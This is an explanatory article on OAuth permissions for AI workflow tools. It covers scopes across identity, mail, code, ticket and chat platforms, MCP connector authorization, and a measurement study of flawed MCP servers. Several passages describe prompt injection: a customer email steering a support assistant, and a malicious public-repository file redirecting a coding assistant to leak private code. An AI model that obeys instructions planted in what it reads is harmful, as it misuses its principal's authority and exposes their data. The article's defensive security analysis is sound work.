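# OAuth access for AI workflow tools across identity, product and messaging systems

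## How OAuth lets an AI workflow tool act in someone's accounts

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets software use a person's account at another service without having the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines its core. Programs routinely use OAuth to reach online mail, calendars, files and chat. In an AI workflow tool, a language model reads from and acts in several of a user's online services, on request or on a schedule. These tools rely on OAuth because data such as mail and tickets sits on other companies' servers, which refuse requests from software that cannot show permission.

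An assistant for a customer-support team might read new customer mail, open a ticket in the team's issue tracker (where staff log bugs and requests) and post a short summary in a chat channel. The support manager connects it to the three services once, and it then runs every few minutes, usually with nobody watching.

Before OAuth, the manager would have typed the mailbox password into the assistant. Hardt lists several problems with this. The application has to store the password, typically in clear text, and can access everything the password protects. The manager cannot revoke one application's access without changing the password, which also revokes access for all the others. A breach of any one application exposes the password and everything it protects. OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string that represents specific permissions for a limited time.

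### From the consent screen to the first call

The standard distinguishes four roles. The resource owner is whoever can give permission, here the manager. The client is the application that requests access, here the assistant's connector, which links the assistant to one outside service. Connectors often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which AI applications call outside tools. The authorization server obtains the owner's consent and issues tokens. The resource server holds the data and accepts or refuses each call. One company may run both servers. In a workplace, the authorization server is often the identity provider, the system that holds the organisation's accounts and signs people in, such as Google Workspace or Microsoft Entra.

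The assistant's developer first registers the client with the authorization server and lists the web addresses to which the server may return a user's browser. The server then issues a client identifier, which is not secret. A client that runs on a secure server usually also gets a secret or a key, and Hardt calls this kind of client "confidential". An app on a phone or laptop is "public" because it cannot keep a secret from whoever holds the device.

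When the manager clicks "connect mailbox", the assistant sends the browser to the authorization server. The request includes the client identifier, the return address, the requested permissions and a random value named `state`. Hardt defines no field for describing the job itself, so the server receives a request to read mail with no information about tickets or summaries.

The server first compares the return address with the registered one. Loose matching can let an attacker divert the reply, so *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the IETF's security advice for OAuth, requires an exact match, with a small exception for apps that receive the reply on the user's own machine. Next the server signs the manager in, out of the assistant's view, with whatever password and second factor the organisation requires. It then shows a consent screen,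 where the manager accepts or declines. On Microsoft's version, the key details are the list of permissions and the publisher's identity.

If the manager accepts, the server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code and the same `state` value. The assistant checks that the value matches the one it sent, because a different value suggests that somebody else started the request. The code doesn't give access to any mail, but the assistant can exchange it for a token that does. Hardt limits the code to a single use by this client with this return address, and recommends that it expire within ten minutes. If someone presents the code a second time, the server must refuse it and should cancel any tokens already issued for it.

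To redeem the code, the assistant sends it directly to the authorization server, outside the browser, and authenticates itself with its own secret or key. The server checks that it issued this code to this client, that the code is still valid and that the return address has not changed. It then sends back an access token and, if its policy allows, a refresh token.

This extra step is meant to keep the token out of the browser, where browsing history or other software could expose it. An older variant, the implicit grant, delivered the token through the browser, and Lodderstedt and colleagues advise against it. They ban another early variant, in which the user typed their password into the client.

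A thief can still catch the code on its way back. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015), in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients*, describe how this works on a phone: a malicious app registers itself for the same kind of return address as the genuine app, receives the code in its place and redeems it. This was no thought experiment, since the attack had already turned up in the wild. Their remedy, PKCE (pronounced "pixy"), makes the client prove at the end of the exchange that it was there at the start. The client invents a random string of 43 to 128 characters, the code verifier, and keeps it. With its first request it sends only a scrambled form, the code challenge:

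`code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code_verifier))`

SHA-256 is a hash function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, and BASE64URL rewrites its result in characters that are safe in a web address. When the client redeems the code, it sends the verifier. The server applies the same formula and issues tokens only if the result equals the challenge it stored earlier, so a thief who has the code but not the verifier can't get tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues require PKCE for public clients, recommend it for confidential ones and require every authorization server to support it. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, a December 2025 draft by Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, proposes additions to this advice for threats discovered since.

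The assistant can now request the mail. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard on the use of tokens, places the access token in a header of each web request, as in `Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM`. The resource server must check that the token is valid and unexpired and that its permissions cover the request. Under current practice, it should also check that the authorization server issued the token for this particular resource server. The server returns error 401 for an expired token and error 403 for one with too little permission. The core standard does not specify how a server verifies a token. The token may identify a record that the server looks up, or it may contain the permissions itself, protected by a digital signature.

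### Scopes and tokens

A scope is a named permission attached to a token. Each authorization server defines its own scope names, and there is no central registry. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* lists `Calendars.Read` for reading a user's calendar, `Calendars.ReadWrite` for changing it and `Mail.Send` for sending mail as the user. A client requests scopes, and the server may grant fewer than requested. If it does, it must send the client the list of scopes it granted.

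The client sends an access token with each call. The token usually expires soon after it is issued, and the sample responses in the standards give it one hour. Most deployments use bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that any party in possession can use in every way that any other party in possession can, without proving anything further, so a copied token works as well as the original. Servers can also tie a token to one sender, who must then demonstrate knowledge of a secret before the server will accept it. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that servers should do this, though "should" is weaker than "must" in these standards.

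Refresh tokens last longer than access tokens. The client sends a refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the mail or chat service, and receives a new access token. It can request the original scopes or fewer, but not more. This lets the support assistant keep working overnight, when the manager isn't there to approve access again. Microsoft's consent page accurately describes this permission as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to", but users can easily overlook it.

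Refresh tokens are also a target for thieves, as Lodderstedt and colleagues point out, because each one represents all the access the user granted to that client. One defence is to issue a new refresh token at every renewal and retire the old one. If a thief and the genuine client both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a retired token. The authorization server cannot determine whether the thief or the client presented it, so it cancels the current token, and the client has to ask the user for consent again.

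### Whose authority the tool borrows

So far the assistant has acted for one person who was present to agree. This is delegated permission, and it is limited by both the scopes the client holds and the user's own rights. In Microsoft's example, an application with the delegated permission `Files.Read.All` can read only the files the signed-in user can open. With the application permission of the same name, the application acts without a user and can read any file in the organisation.

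At Microsoft, users can consent to many delegated permissions for their own data, but generally only an administrator can approve application permissions, which let an app act as itself. For this kind of access, the core OAuth standard provides the client credentials grant, in which the app presents its own secret or key and receives an access token, with no browser or consent screen at the time. This suits backups and other background jobs. It would also work for the support assistant, but could give it much wider access. A delegated permission to read mail may let the assistant read the manager's whole mailbox, including salary letters. An application permission for mail, similar in scope to `Files.Read.All` for files, would let it read everyone's mailbox unless an administrator restricted it by other means.

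Granting access to an account also differs from signing in with it, though the screens look much alike. A button such as "sign in with Google" is used to identify the user. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) states that OAuth alone cannot do this, because an access token gives access to a resource and does not identify a person. The standard adds a scope named `openid` and a second kind of token, the ID token, which lists its issuer, the user, the client it was issued to and its expiry time. A manager can sign in to the assistant this way without giving it access to their mailbox. But one request can ask for both, so a click that feels like logging in may also let the assistant into the manager's mail.

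The support assistant needs these grants, a grant being the standing permission from which a client obtains its tokens:

- at the mail service, permission to read messages in the support mailbox, without permission to send or delete;
- at the issue tracker, permission to create tickets in the support team's project;
- at the chat service, permission to post in one channel.

Each grant comes with its own tokens and needs a refresh token or an equivalent arrangement so that scheduled runs can continue until somebody withdraws the grant. Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Lodderstedt and colleagues apply it to access tokens, partly so that a leaked token does less damage. A given service may not offer permissions as narrow as the ones in this list.

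### The confused deputy

Even a narrow grant can be misused, a problem that is older than the web. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates code into runnable form) could write a debugging report to any file the user named. Hardy's colleagues also wanted it to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging report. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that directory, and let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

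According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the people who installed it, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the report had been correct until someone gave the compiler an extra right. Hardy doubted that having the compiler refuse certain file names would work, because some requests to write in that directory might be legitimate and the list of sensitive files would keep growing. He preferred to use a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the report's destination, which they could do only if they already had one.

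The support assistant is a deputy of the same kind. A customer has no right to open tickets in the tracker or post in the team's channel, but can send an email to the assistant, which holds tokens that allow both. If the email contains instructions and the model follows them (an attack that security researchers call prompt injection), the customer is using the manager's authority, even though every token involved is valid. Hardy's remedy also does not fit this case well, because the compiler's user had some authority to hand over, while a stranger sending an email has none. Whatever the assistant does in response therefore uses the manager's authority.

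### Fixed code and run-time choices

An ordinary program that turns mail into tickets might hold the same tokens, with the same scopes, as an AI workflow tool. Its developer wrote each step into the code. For each new message, the program creates a ticket, copies the subject into the title and posts the ticket number in a specified channel. A reviewer can read the code and list the kinds of call it makes. If the mail permission also covers deletion but the code never deletes anything, the extra permission does little harm until someone steals the token or changes the code.

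The assistant's model chooses which calls to make while the tool runs. It receives the email, the manager's standing instructions and a list of available actions, then outputs the name of an action and its details. Which project the ticket goes to, how the summary reads and whether anything is posted depend on how the model interprets the email. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. It argues that a credential can establish which agent is calling but cannot guarantee what the agent will do.

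*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the mismatch to what a scope describes. A scope can permit money transfers but does not specify a transfer of $100 to Bob, so the bank's server can't distinguish that transfer from any other the scope permits. Similarly, because the assistant has permission to post, the support team's chat service will accept either a two-line summary of a login problem or the customer's entire message, including a card number. The service would also have accepted either post from the ordinary program, but the developer's code ruled out the second. With the assistant, whether the card number ends up in the channel depends on what the model writes.

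## What a grant reaches in identity, product and messaging systems

The model can copy a card number into a channel only if one grant lets it read the number and another lets it post. The scopes that platforms offer rarely match what a job requires. Some describe kinds of action, and some let an administrator pick particular repositories or teams. With many, the permissions of the account the tool signs in with set the actual limit.

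### Mail and files

Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 supply mail and files as well as accounts, so a grant from the identity provider is often the widest one an AI workflow tool holds. In Gmail, the `gmail.readonly` scope lets a client view all of a user's messages and settings, while `gmail.send` only lets it send mail. `gmail.modify` allows reading, composing and sending, and excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. `gmail.metadata` shows headers and labels without the text of messages. None of these scopes can be limited to a single label, a single sender or this week's mail, so letting a tool read the manager's customer mail means letting it read the whole mailbox. Google's add-on scopes are narrower because they open messages only while the user is working with the add-on, but an assistant that runs overnight can't rely on them.

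Google also ranks scopes by sensitivity. It calls `gmail.send` "sensitive" and `gmail.readonly` "restricted", a stricter class in which a developer who stores the data on servers must pass a security assessment. That ranking is reasonable when each scope is considered alone, because reading a mailbox exposes far more than sending from it. It fits AI workflow tools less well, because a model that can read private data from any source can leak it if it also has permission to send.

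For files, the gap between broad and narrow scopes is wider. According to Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, the `drive` scope gives an app access to everything in the user's Drive, including the power to delete and share files. `drive.file` covers only files that the user opens or creates with the app, and Google encourages developers to use it. That is enough for an assistant that needs three policy documents, but not for a tool meant to answer questions from all of a user's files, which is presumably why such tools request `drive.readonly`.

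Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft 365, divides mail permissions differently. `Mail.ReadWrite` lets a client create, change and delete messages but not send them. Delegated `Mail.Read` covers only the signed-in user's own mailbox, so it does not reach the support mailbox, which several people share. To read that mailbox through the manager's account, the assistant needs `Mail.Read.Shared`, which also lets it read the manager's own mail and any other mail that colleagues have shared with the manager.

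Permission names are an unreliable guide to breadth. Microsoft explains that terms such as `All`, `Selected` or `OwnedBy` in a name indicate how much an app can reach, and that a permission without one gives access only to the signed-in user's data by default. But the application permission `Mail.Read` has no such term and covers every mailbox, unless an administrator limits it to particular ones with a separate setting called an application access policy. If it is limited to the support mailbox, it is narrower than the manager's delegated permission.

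### Domain-wide delegation

Google's nearest counterpart to an application permission is domain-wide delegation, which lets an app reach users' data without asking them. According to Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation*, a super administrator, the most powerful role in a Workspace account, enters the app's client identifier in the admin console, lists the scopes it may use and clicks "Authorize". If the organisation has switched on multi-party approval, another super administrator must agree. The client is often a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. Once authorised, it can act as one user after another.

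The scopes on that list limit the types of data the service account can reach but, as Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* points out, not which users it can impersonate. A service account with `gmail.readonly` can therefore read the chief executive's mail as easily as the support team's. Google advises administrators to avoid domain-wide delegation wherever ordinary consent, or direct access by the service account, would be enough.

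Companies that make workflow tools present the same reach as a convenience. Sim, which makes one such tool, suggests a workflow that acts as each employee in turn and copies the text of their Google Docs into a shared knowledge base, without any of them signing in. Unless the workflow also copies each document's sharing settings, anyone who can search the knowledge base may find text that its author had not shared with anyone.

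### Reading the directory and changing it

A directory records an organisation's people, groups and applications. A tool that routes tickets may need to look up team membership but almost never needs to change it. Google, Microsoft and Okta (which sells sign-in and account management to other companies) all have separate scopes for reading and changing membership. The table draws on Google's *Choose Directory API scopes*, Microsoft's permissions reference and Okta's *OAuth 2.0 Scopes*. It leaves out the `admin.directory` prefix that all Google's scope names share.

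| What the client can do | Google | Microsoft Graph | Okta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read users | `user.readonly` | `User.Read.All` | `okta.users.read` |
| Read group membership | `group.member.readonly` | `GroupMember.Read.All` | `okta.groups.read` |
| Change group membership | `group.member` | `GroupMember.ReadWrite.All` | `okta.groups.manage` |
| Change credentials | `user.security` | `User-PasswordProfile.ReadWrite.All` | `okta.users.manage` |
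| Hand out further authority | `rolemanagement` | `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` | `okta.roles.manage` |

The delegated version of `Group.Read.All` exposes more than the membership list. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Understanding How Graph Permissions for Groups Work* (2026), it also gives an app access to the contents of any group the user belongs to, including conversations, files and notes. An app that only needs to know who is in a group can use `GroupMember.Read.All`.

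Unlike the other rows, the bottom rows list permissions that let a client enlarge its own access, so approving one means approving whatever the client might later give itself. Microsoft cautions that `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` allows an application to grant additional privileges to itself, to other applications or to any user. `Application.ReadWrite.All` lets a client manage the credentials of other applications and so act as them. A client that holds `Directory.ReadWrite.All` as a delegated permission can't use it to reset passwords, but Microsoft still calls the access it gives "broadly equivalent to a global tenant admin", the administrator who controls the organisation's whole account.

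Okta's scopes form a hierarchy in which `manage` includes everything `read` allows. Only a super administrator can grant scopes to an app, and a user's token works only within that user's own rights, as with Microsoft's delegated permissions. If a read-only administrator signs in, Okta will issue a token that lists a `manage` scope but refuse the call when the client tries to change something. A token can therefore list more access than it gives. If an administrator with broader rights later signed in, the app could make those changes without new approval.

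Some products need the permissions in the lower rows. According to Serval's *Okta* documentation, the company's automation product, once connected, can use any capability of Okta's management interface, including managing users and groups. That access suits software meant to create accounts for new employees and close them for leavers. Granting any of the lower-row permissions to the support assistant would be a mistake.

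### Code, customer records and tickets

GitHub, where companies keep source code, offers two ways to connect. One is an ordinary OAuth app, which must request the scope `repo` to use private repositories. This scope gives full read and write access to every public and private repository the user can reach, and also covers things like collaborators and webhooks (automatic notices to other systems). OAuth apps can't request read-only access to private code or access to issues alone, so an app that only needs to file a bug report in a private repository also gets write access to the code.

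A GitHub App, the newer type, has separate read or write permissions for each kind of content, and whoever installs it chooses which repositories it can access. The support assistant could have write access to issues in one repository and no access to the code. Its tokens also expire after an hour. However, the installer can weaken the repository limit by choosing "all repositories", which includes any created later.

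In Salesforce, which holds customer records and support cases, the `api` scope lets a client work with data through Salesforce's programming interfaces and doesn't single out any type of record. The data the client can read depends instead on which record types and fields the account behind the token can open, and which records colleagues have shared with that account. A support agent's token might reach a few thousand cases. With the same scope, a token for an integration account that has permission to view all data reaches the whole customer database. Administrators sometimes choose that permission to avoid breaking the integration.

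Atlassian's issue tracker, Jira, works in much the same way. The scope `write:jira-work` lets a client create, edit, delete and comment on issues in any project where the user has those rights. Atlassian also publishes narrower scopes that separate writing an issue from deleting one, but these don't limit access to particular projects either. To confine the support assistant to the support team's project, somebody has to give it its own account with rights only in that project.

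### Messages

Slack issues two main types of token, and the type matters more to an app's access than most scopes do. A user token lets the app act as the person who approved it. With the four history scopes (for public channels, private channels, group messages and direct messages), the app can read nearly everything that person can read, and with `chat:write` it can post as them. A bot token lets the app act as itself. The app can then read history only in conversations that include its bot, so the people in a private channel decide whether to let it in. With `chat:write` it can post in conversations the bot has joined, and adding `chat:write.public` lets it post in every public channel.

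Slack's `incoming-webhook` scope is even narrower, and is enough for a tool that only needs to post, such as the support assistant. The person installing the app picks a channel, and the app receives a URL that can post there but cannot read anything.

In May 2025 Slack restricted how fast some apps can copy conversations. Apps sold outside the Slack Marketplace, its directory of reviewed apps, may request message history once a minute and receive at most 15 messages per request. At first, this limit applied only to new apps and new installations. Marketplace apps, and apps that a company builds for its own use, kept a limit of about 50 requests a minute, with up to roughly 1,000 messages per request. Slack's revised terms also forbade bulk export and training language models on data from its APIs. Slack has since moved AI tools towards searching messages in place. In October 2025 it announced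 a Real-Time Search API and an MCP server, which let a tool query messages when it needs them instead of keeping its own copy.

These limits slow copying but don't narrow any permission. At 15 messages a minute, an app can still collect 21,600 in a day, enough to copy many channels in full. Searching messages in place leaves fewer copies at the vendor for an attacker to steal. It also lets a model directly retrieve the one message that contains a password, which in a bulk export would be one of thousands.

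In Microsoft Teams, the delegated permission `Chat.Read` lets an app read the user's one-to-one and group chats, and by default the user can approve it without an administrator. Reading channel messages through `ChannelMessage.Read.All` requires an administrator's approval. Microsoft also lists permissions tied to a single team or chat, such as `ChannelMessage.Send.Group`, which lets an app post in one team's channels without a signed-in user. An assistant that should post in only one channel can therefore post in all of that team's channels. This excess access is small compared with that of a user token that reaches every conversation its owner has.

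### How reach grows by combination

A scope list describes access to the data in one service, but that data can often be used to get into accounts on other services. For example, many websites reset passwords through a link sent to the account's registered email address. Someone who can read that mailbox through an AI tool's token can request a reset and use the link. A second factor or company-wide sign-in blocks this at only some services. The consent screen for `gmail.readonly` lists viewing messages and settings but leaves out the user's accounts elsewhere.

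Chats and tickets carry secrets more directly, because people paste them there. An engineer might send a colleague a database password, or a customer might attach a log file that contains a key. In 2025, thieves who had stolen tokens from Drift, a sales chat product, searched Salesforce support cases for passwords and keys like these.

Directory groups extend a grant's reach in a third way. Administrators commonly assign applications to groups, and Okta offers this as a standard option during app setup. Adding an account to the finance group can therefore give that account access to the payroll system. A tool whose scope covers only group management has, in effect, some control over every application that relies on those groups.

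Google's `drive.scripts` scope lets an app edit the small programs that users attach to their documents. Google notes that if one of those programs already has access to Gmail, the app could change it to send mail on the user's behalf, even though the app itself has no mail scope.

### Paths between systems

Suppose a mail service lets a tool read messages and a chat service lets the same tool post. Together, the two grants allow the tool to copy mail into a chat channel, but neither service's permissions describe this. The mail service can't track where its data goes after the tool reads it, and the chat service can't trace the source of what the tool posts.

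*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates a graph of authority, which records who passed permission to whom, from a graph of information, which records where content came from and where it can flow. OAuth scopes belong to the authority graph and data paths to the information graph, so a set of grants can be entirely proper as permissions and still allow flows of information that nobody considered.

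A tool that can read *r* systems and write to *w* systems has *r* × *w* possible paths from source to destination. If it can both read and write to three systems, it has nine paths, six of which cross from one system to another.

| Read from | Write to mail | Write to tracker | Write to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Forward a private thread to an outsider | Copy a customer's message into a ticket | Post a summary in a channel |
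| Tracker | Send a customer an internal comment | Copy a security bug into an open project | Announce an unfixed flaw |
| Chat | Mail a colleague's remark to a client | Put a pasted password into a ticket | Repeat a private chat in a public channel |

The support assistant's job uses two of the nine: mail to tracker and mail to chat. The narrow grants set out earlier permit only those two, since they let the assistant read mail and write to the tracker and chat. If each connector requests read and write access by default, the assistant gains the other seven. Connecting a fourth system the same way would bring the total to 16, including 12 between different systems, but the person who clicks "connect" sees only the fourth system's consent screen.

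A path within one system can also do harm. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a case from early 2025 in which a malicious file in a public GitHub repository redirected a developer's assistant, which then used a second tool to send out data from private repositories. A GitHub App installed only on the public repository would have had no access to the private data. Shen and colleagues also point out that tools that monitor a company's network for outgoing data often don't inspect MCP messages, and that an agent can infer a private fact by combining several innocuous sources. No scope on any one of those sources would prevent that inference. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on this kind of aggregation as one of the two main gaps in existing mechanisms.

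### What the task needs and what the grants permit

Some invented but plausible numbers show the size of the excess for the support assistant. In this example, 40 customer messages arrive in a day. The support mailbox holds 20,000 messages and the manager's own mailbox holds 30,000. The manager can create tickets in 25 Jira projects and post in 60 Slack channels. The last row multiplies the number of messages the assistant can read by the number of projects and channels it can write to, which gives the number of ways a message could end up in one of those places.

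| Illustrative figures | What the day's task needs | Grants through the manager's account | Narrower grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the assistant can read | 40 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Projects it can write to | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| Channels it can post in | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Message-to-destination pairs | 80 | 4,250,000 | 40,000 |

The middle column is based on `Mail.Read.Shared`, `write:jira-work` and a Slack user token, all acting as the manager. The narrower grants use existing platform features: an application permission for mail that an administrator has restricted to the support mailbox, a Jira account with rights in one project, and a Slack webhook for one channel. They require some administrative work and remove about 99 per cent of the pairs.

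Most of that gain comes from cutting the number of destinations from 85 to two. Removing the manager's own mailbox reduces the number of pairs only by a further factor of two and a half, but it may matter more than that because of what a manager's mailbox contains. Some pairs are more dangerous than others, and the number of pairs doesn't measure how often something will go wrong.

The narrower grants still permit 500 times as many pairs as the day's work requires, because the mail permission covers the mailbox's whole history and can't be limited to messages that arrived that day. A scope with that limit would reduce the last column to the 80 pairs in the first. The assistant could still post a customer's card number, though, because the number is in one of the 40 messages it is supposed to read.

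## How authorization passes through connectors and MCP servers

When the connector is a remote MCP server, the support assistant often holds a token only for that server, which holds a different token for the tracker or mailbox behind it. The narrower grants are based on the assumption that the assistant itself holds the token for each service. A stranger can gain the ability to act in the manager's account if a check is missing on either token or on how the server matches them.

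### One connector, two tokens

An MCP server gives the model a list of tools, such as "create ticket", and runs the ones the model picks. Some MCP servers run on the user's own machine and read their credentials from that machine's settings. Remote ones run on the web and can use OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines a remote server that uses OAuth as a resource server, and the AI application's MCP client as the OAuth client. If the data belongs to another company's service, the MCP server is also an OAuth client of that service.

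Suppose a small vendor runs an MCP server for the team's issue tracker, along with the authorization server that protects it. When the manager connects the assistant, one authorization runs inside the other:

1. The assistant calls the MCP server without a token. The server replies with error 401 and the address of a document that names its authorization server.
2. The assistant obtains a client identifier from that authorization server and opens the manager's browser there. The request carries a PKCE challenge and the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
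3. The vendor's consent page asks whether this assistant may use the tracker through the vendor's server.
4. If the manager agrees, the vendor sends the browser on to the tracker's authorization server. Here the vendor's MCP server is the client, with an identifier that the vendor registered in advance. The manager signs in to the tracker and consents again.
5. The tracker returns a code to the MCP server, which exchanges it for a tracker token and stores that token.
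6. The vendor's authorization server issues a code of its own to the assistant, which exchanges it for an MCP token.

From then on, the assistant sends the MCP token with every request. The MCP server checks it, finds the tracker token it stored for this manager and uses it to call the tracker, so the assistant never holds the tracker token.

Authorization now involves four organisations: the manager's employer, the assistant's maker, the connector vendor and the tracker company. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, that MCP authorization can span several organisations. One effect is that the tracker can't distinguish between AI tools, because the MCP server presents the same client identifier whichever tool sent the request. The tracker's consent screen therefore names the connector vendor, not the assistant.

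The arrangement can also narrow access. An MCP server defines its own scopes, so the vendor could offer one that only covers creating tickets in a single project, a limit Jira's scopes can't express. But the stored Jira token would still carry `write:jira-work`, so only the vendor's code would enforce that limit.

### Why a server must not pass a token on

MCP's rules forbid token passthrough, in which the vendor avoids the nested flow by having the assistant obtain a tracker token and send it through the MCP server unchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists several reasons. The tracker's logs could attribute requests to the wrong system, which makes an incident hard to reconstruct. A client with a tracker token could also bypass any request limits on the MCP server by calling the tracker directly. Finally, a server that forwards any token it receives would also forward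 a stolen one, so a thief could use the server to extract data.

A related rule requires an MCP server to refuse any token that was not meant for it. Otherwise, if the assistant also used a currency converter run by a dishonest operator, that operator could take the bearer token sent with each call and use it on the ticket server to open tickets as the manager.

Audience restriction ties a token to one recipient. The client puts the MCP server's address in a `resource` parameter (called a resource indicator in the OAuth standard that defines it), both when it requests authorization and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The authorization server records that address in the token as its audience, and an MCP server must reject any token whose audience is a different address.

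Clients must send the OAuth `resource` parameter, which identifies the MCP server a token is meant for, even though some authorization servers ignore it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* allows an MCP server to confirm by other means that it is the intended recipient, and requires it to reject the token if it can't.

An audience check protects only the MCP token. Someone who steals the tracker token from the vendor's token store can call the tracker directly, bypassing the MCP server.

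### How the rules developed

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, mainly to connect a model to programs on the same machine. The first version had no authentication requirements for remote servers, and the authentication rules then changed four times in under two years.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for servers reached over the web, with PKCE; dynamic client registration recommended |
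| June 2025 | A document in which each server names its authorization server; the `resource` parameter; audience checks |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred for registration; requests for further scopes as they become necessary |
| July 2026 | Dynamic client registration deprecated; clients check which authorization server sent a reply |

OAuth 2.1 is a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. The March version of Model Context Protocol (2025) allows a separate authorization server, but in its worked example the MCP server issues its own tokens. The June revision made a separate server easier to use by giving clients a standard way to find the right one, which could be a company's existing identity provider.

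The November 2025 change to scopes lets an assistant start with few permissions. If a call needs more, the MCP server refuses it with error 403 and lists the required scopes. The client then requests a new token that carries both its earlier scopes and the new ones. This is a reasonable way to avoid asking for everything at the start, but it only adds scopes, so an assistant that needed write access for one job in January may still have it in June. There is also nobody to approve new scopes during an overnight run.

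MCP's July 2026 revision requires clients to store their credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and never to use them with another server (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). It also sets a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so dynamic registration will remain part of MCP until at least July 2027.

One thing has stayed the same: authorization is still optional. A server that lets anyone call its tools doesn't break MCP's rules.

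### Registration between strangers

Registering an application in advance with each authorization server works for a mail connector, because there are only a few large mail services. It does not work well for MCP, where a user may find a server that the assistant's developer has never heard of. Carleton and Parecki (2025) point out in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* that the server may not have existed when the client shipped, and that asking users to register the client themselves makes them manage credentials by hand.

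With dynamic client registration, the client registers itself on the spot by sending its name and return addresses to a registration endpoint and receiving a client identifier. No person at the service reviews the request. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, whose survey of live servers is discussed below, attribute the popularity of dynamic registration to the variety of MCP clients, which include desktop applications, code editors and cloud-hosted agents.

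The drawback is that the authorization server has only the client's own claim about its identity. Anyone can register under the name of a well-known assistant and supply their own redirect URI. Carleton and Parecki also complain that the server's database of registrations has no natural limit, and that the server has to determine when each one should expire.

Open registration is riskier when the MCP server is itself a client of another service. Many services record that a user has approved a client and skip the consent screen next time. The tracker treats every AI tool that connects through the vendor's MCP server as the same client, so once the manager has approved one tool, the tracker may let a stranger's newly registered tool through without asking. MCP's security guidance calls this a confused deputy problem and requires the MCP server to itself ask for consent for each client before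 sending the browser on to the other service. The consent page must name the client, list the permissions at that service and show the return address. According to MCP's current guidance, some of these intermediary servers remain exposed even though dynamic registration is now deprecated.

A Client ID Metadata Document replaces the registration request. The client's identifier is a web address, such as `https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json`, and the document at that address lists the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the document, confirms that the identifier inside matches the address exactly, and refuses any return address that isn't listed. An impostor who copies the name still can't put a document on the genuine maker's website. An organisation can also accept only clients from domains it trusts. Model Context Protocol's *Client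 Registration* (2026) ranks this method second, after credentials the client already holds for a particular server, and keeps dynamic registration as a fallback.

The weak point is software on a user's own machine. A desktop assistant usually receives its code at a `localhost` address, meaning the same computer, and the genuine document lists that address. A malicious program can use the genuine identifier and listen at the same address, and the consent page will show the genuine assistant's name. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that their proposal does not solve this. The current rules call for authorization servers to display the host name of the return address, and they recommend an extra warning for clients that use only `localhost`. Fetching a document from an address that a stranger supplies also creates a new risk. The address might point inside the authorization server's own network,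 so the server has to block such addresses.

### A survey of live servers

The largest published check of whether remote servers follow this advice is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026). The team searched FOFA and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one an opening MCP message, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of these and found that one was not an MCP server.

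Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55 per cent) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth.

The 40.55 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks. Zhou and colleagues examined some of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One serious exception was a company's customer-records server, meant for internal use, which let anyone who connected query over 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The survey also covers only servers that the two search services index, so it misses those on private networks, where many companies would put an internal tool.

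Zhou and colleagues wanted to test the whole authorization process on the OAuth servers. Registering by hand with each one would have taken too long, so they kept only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration. From these they removed 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no authentication after all and 7 that replied without any user taking part. They could not test another 573, 316 of them because of strict corporate access controls, leaving 119 servers.

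The researchers connected to these servers through an ordinary MCP client, the Copilot assistant in the VS Code editor, and recorded the traffic. Their software grouped the messages into complete authorizations and looked for nine flaws, in some cases by altering a request to see whether the server still accepted it. People then checked all 379 alerts by hand and confirmed 325. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have touched real users' data.

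All 119 servers had at least one flaw.

| Missing check | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Limits on which return addresses an anonymous client may register | 114 |
| Insistence on PKCE in its secure form | 81 |
| Display of the return address on the consent page | 72 |
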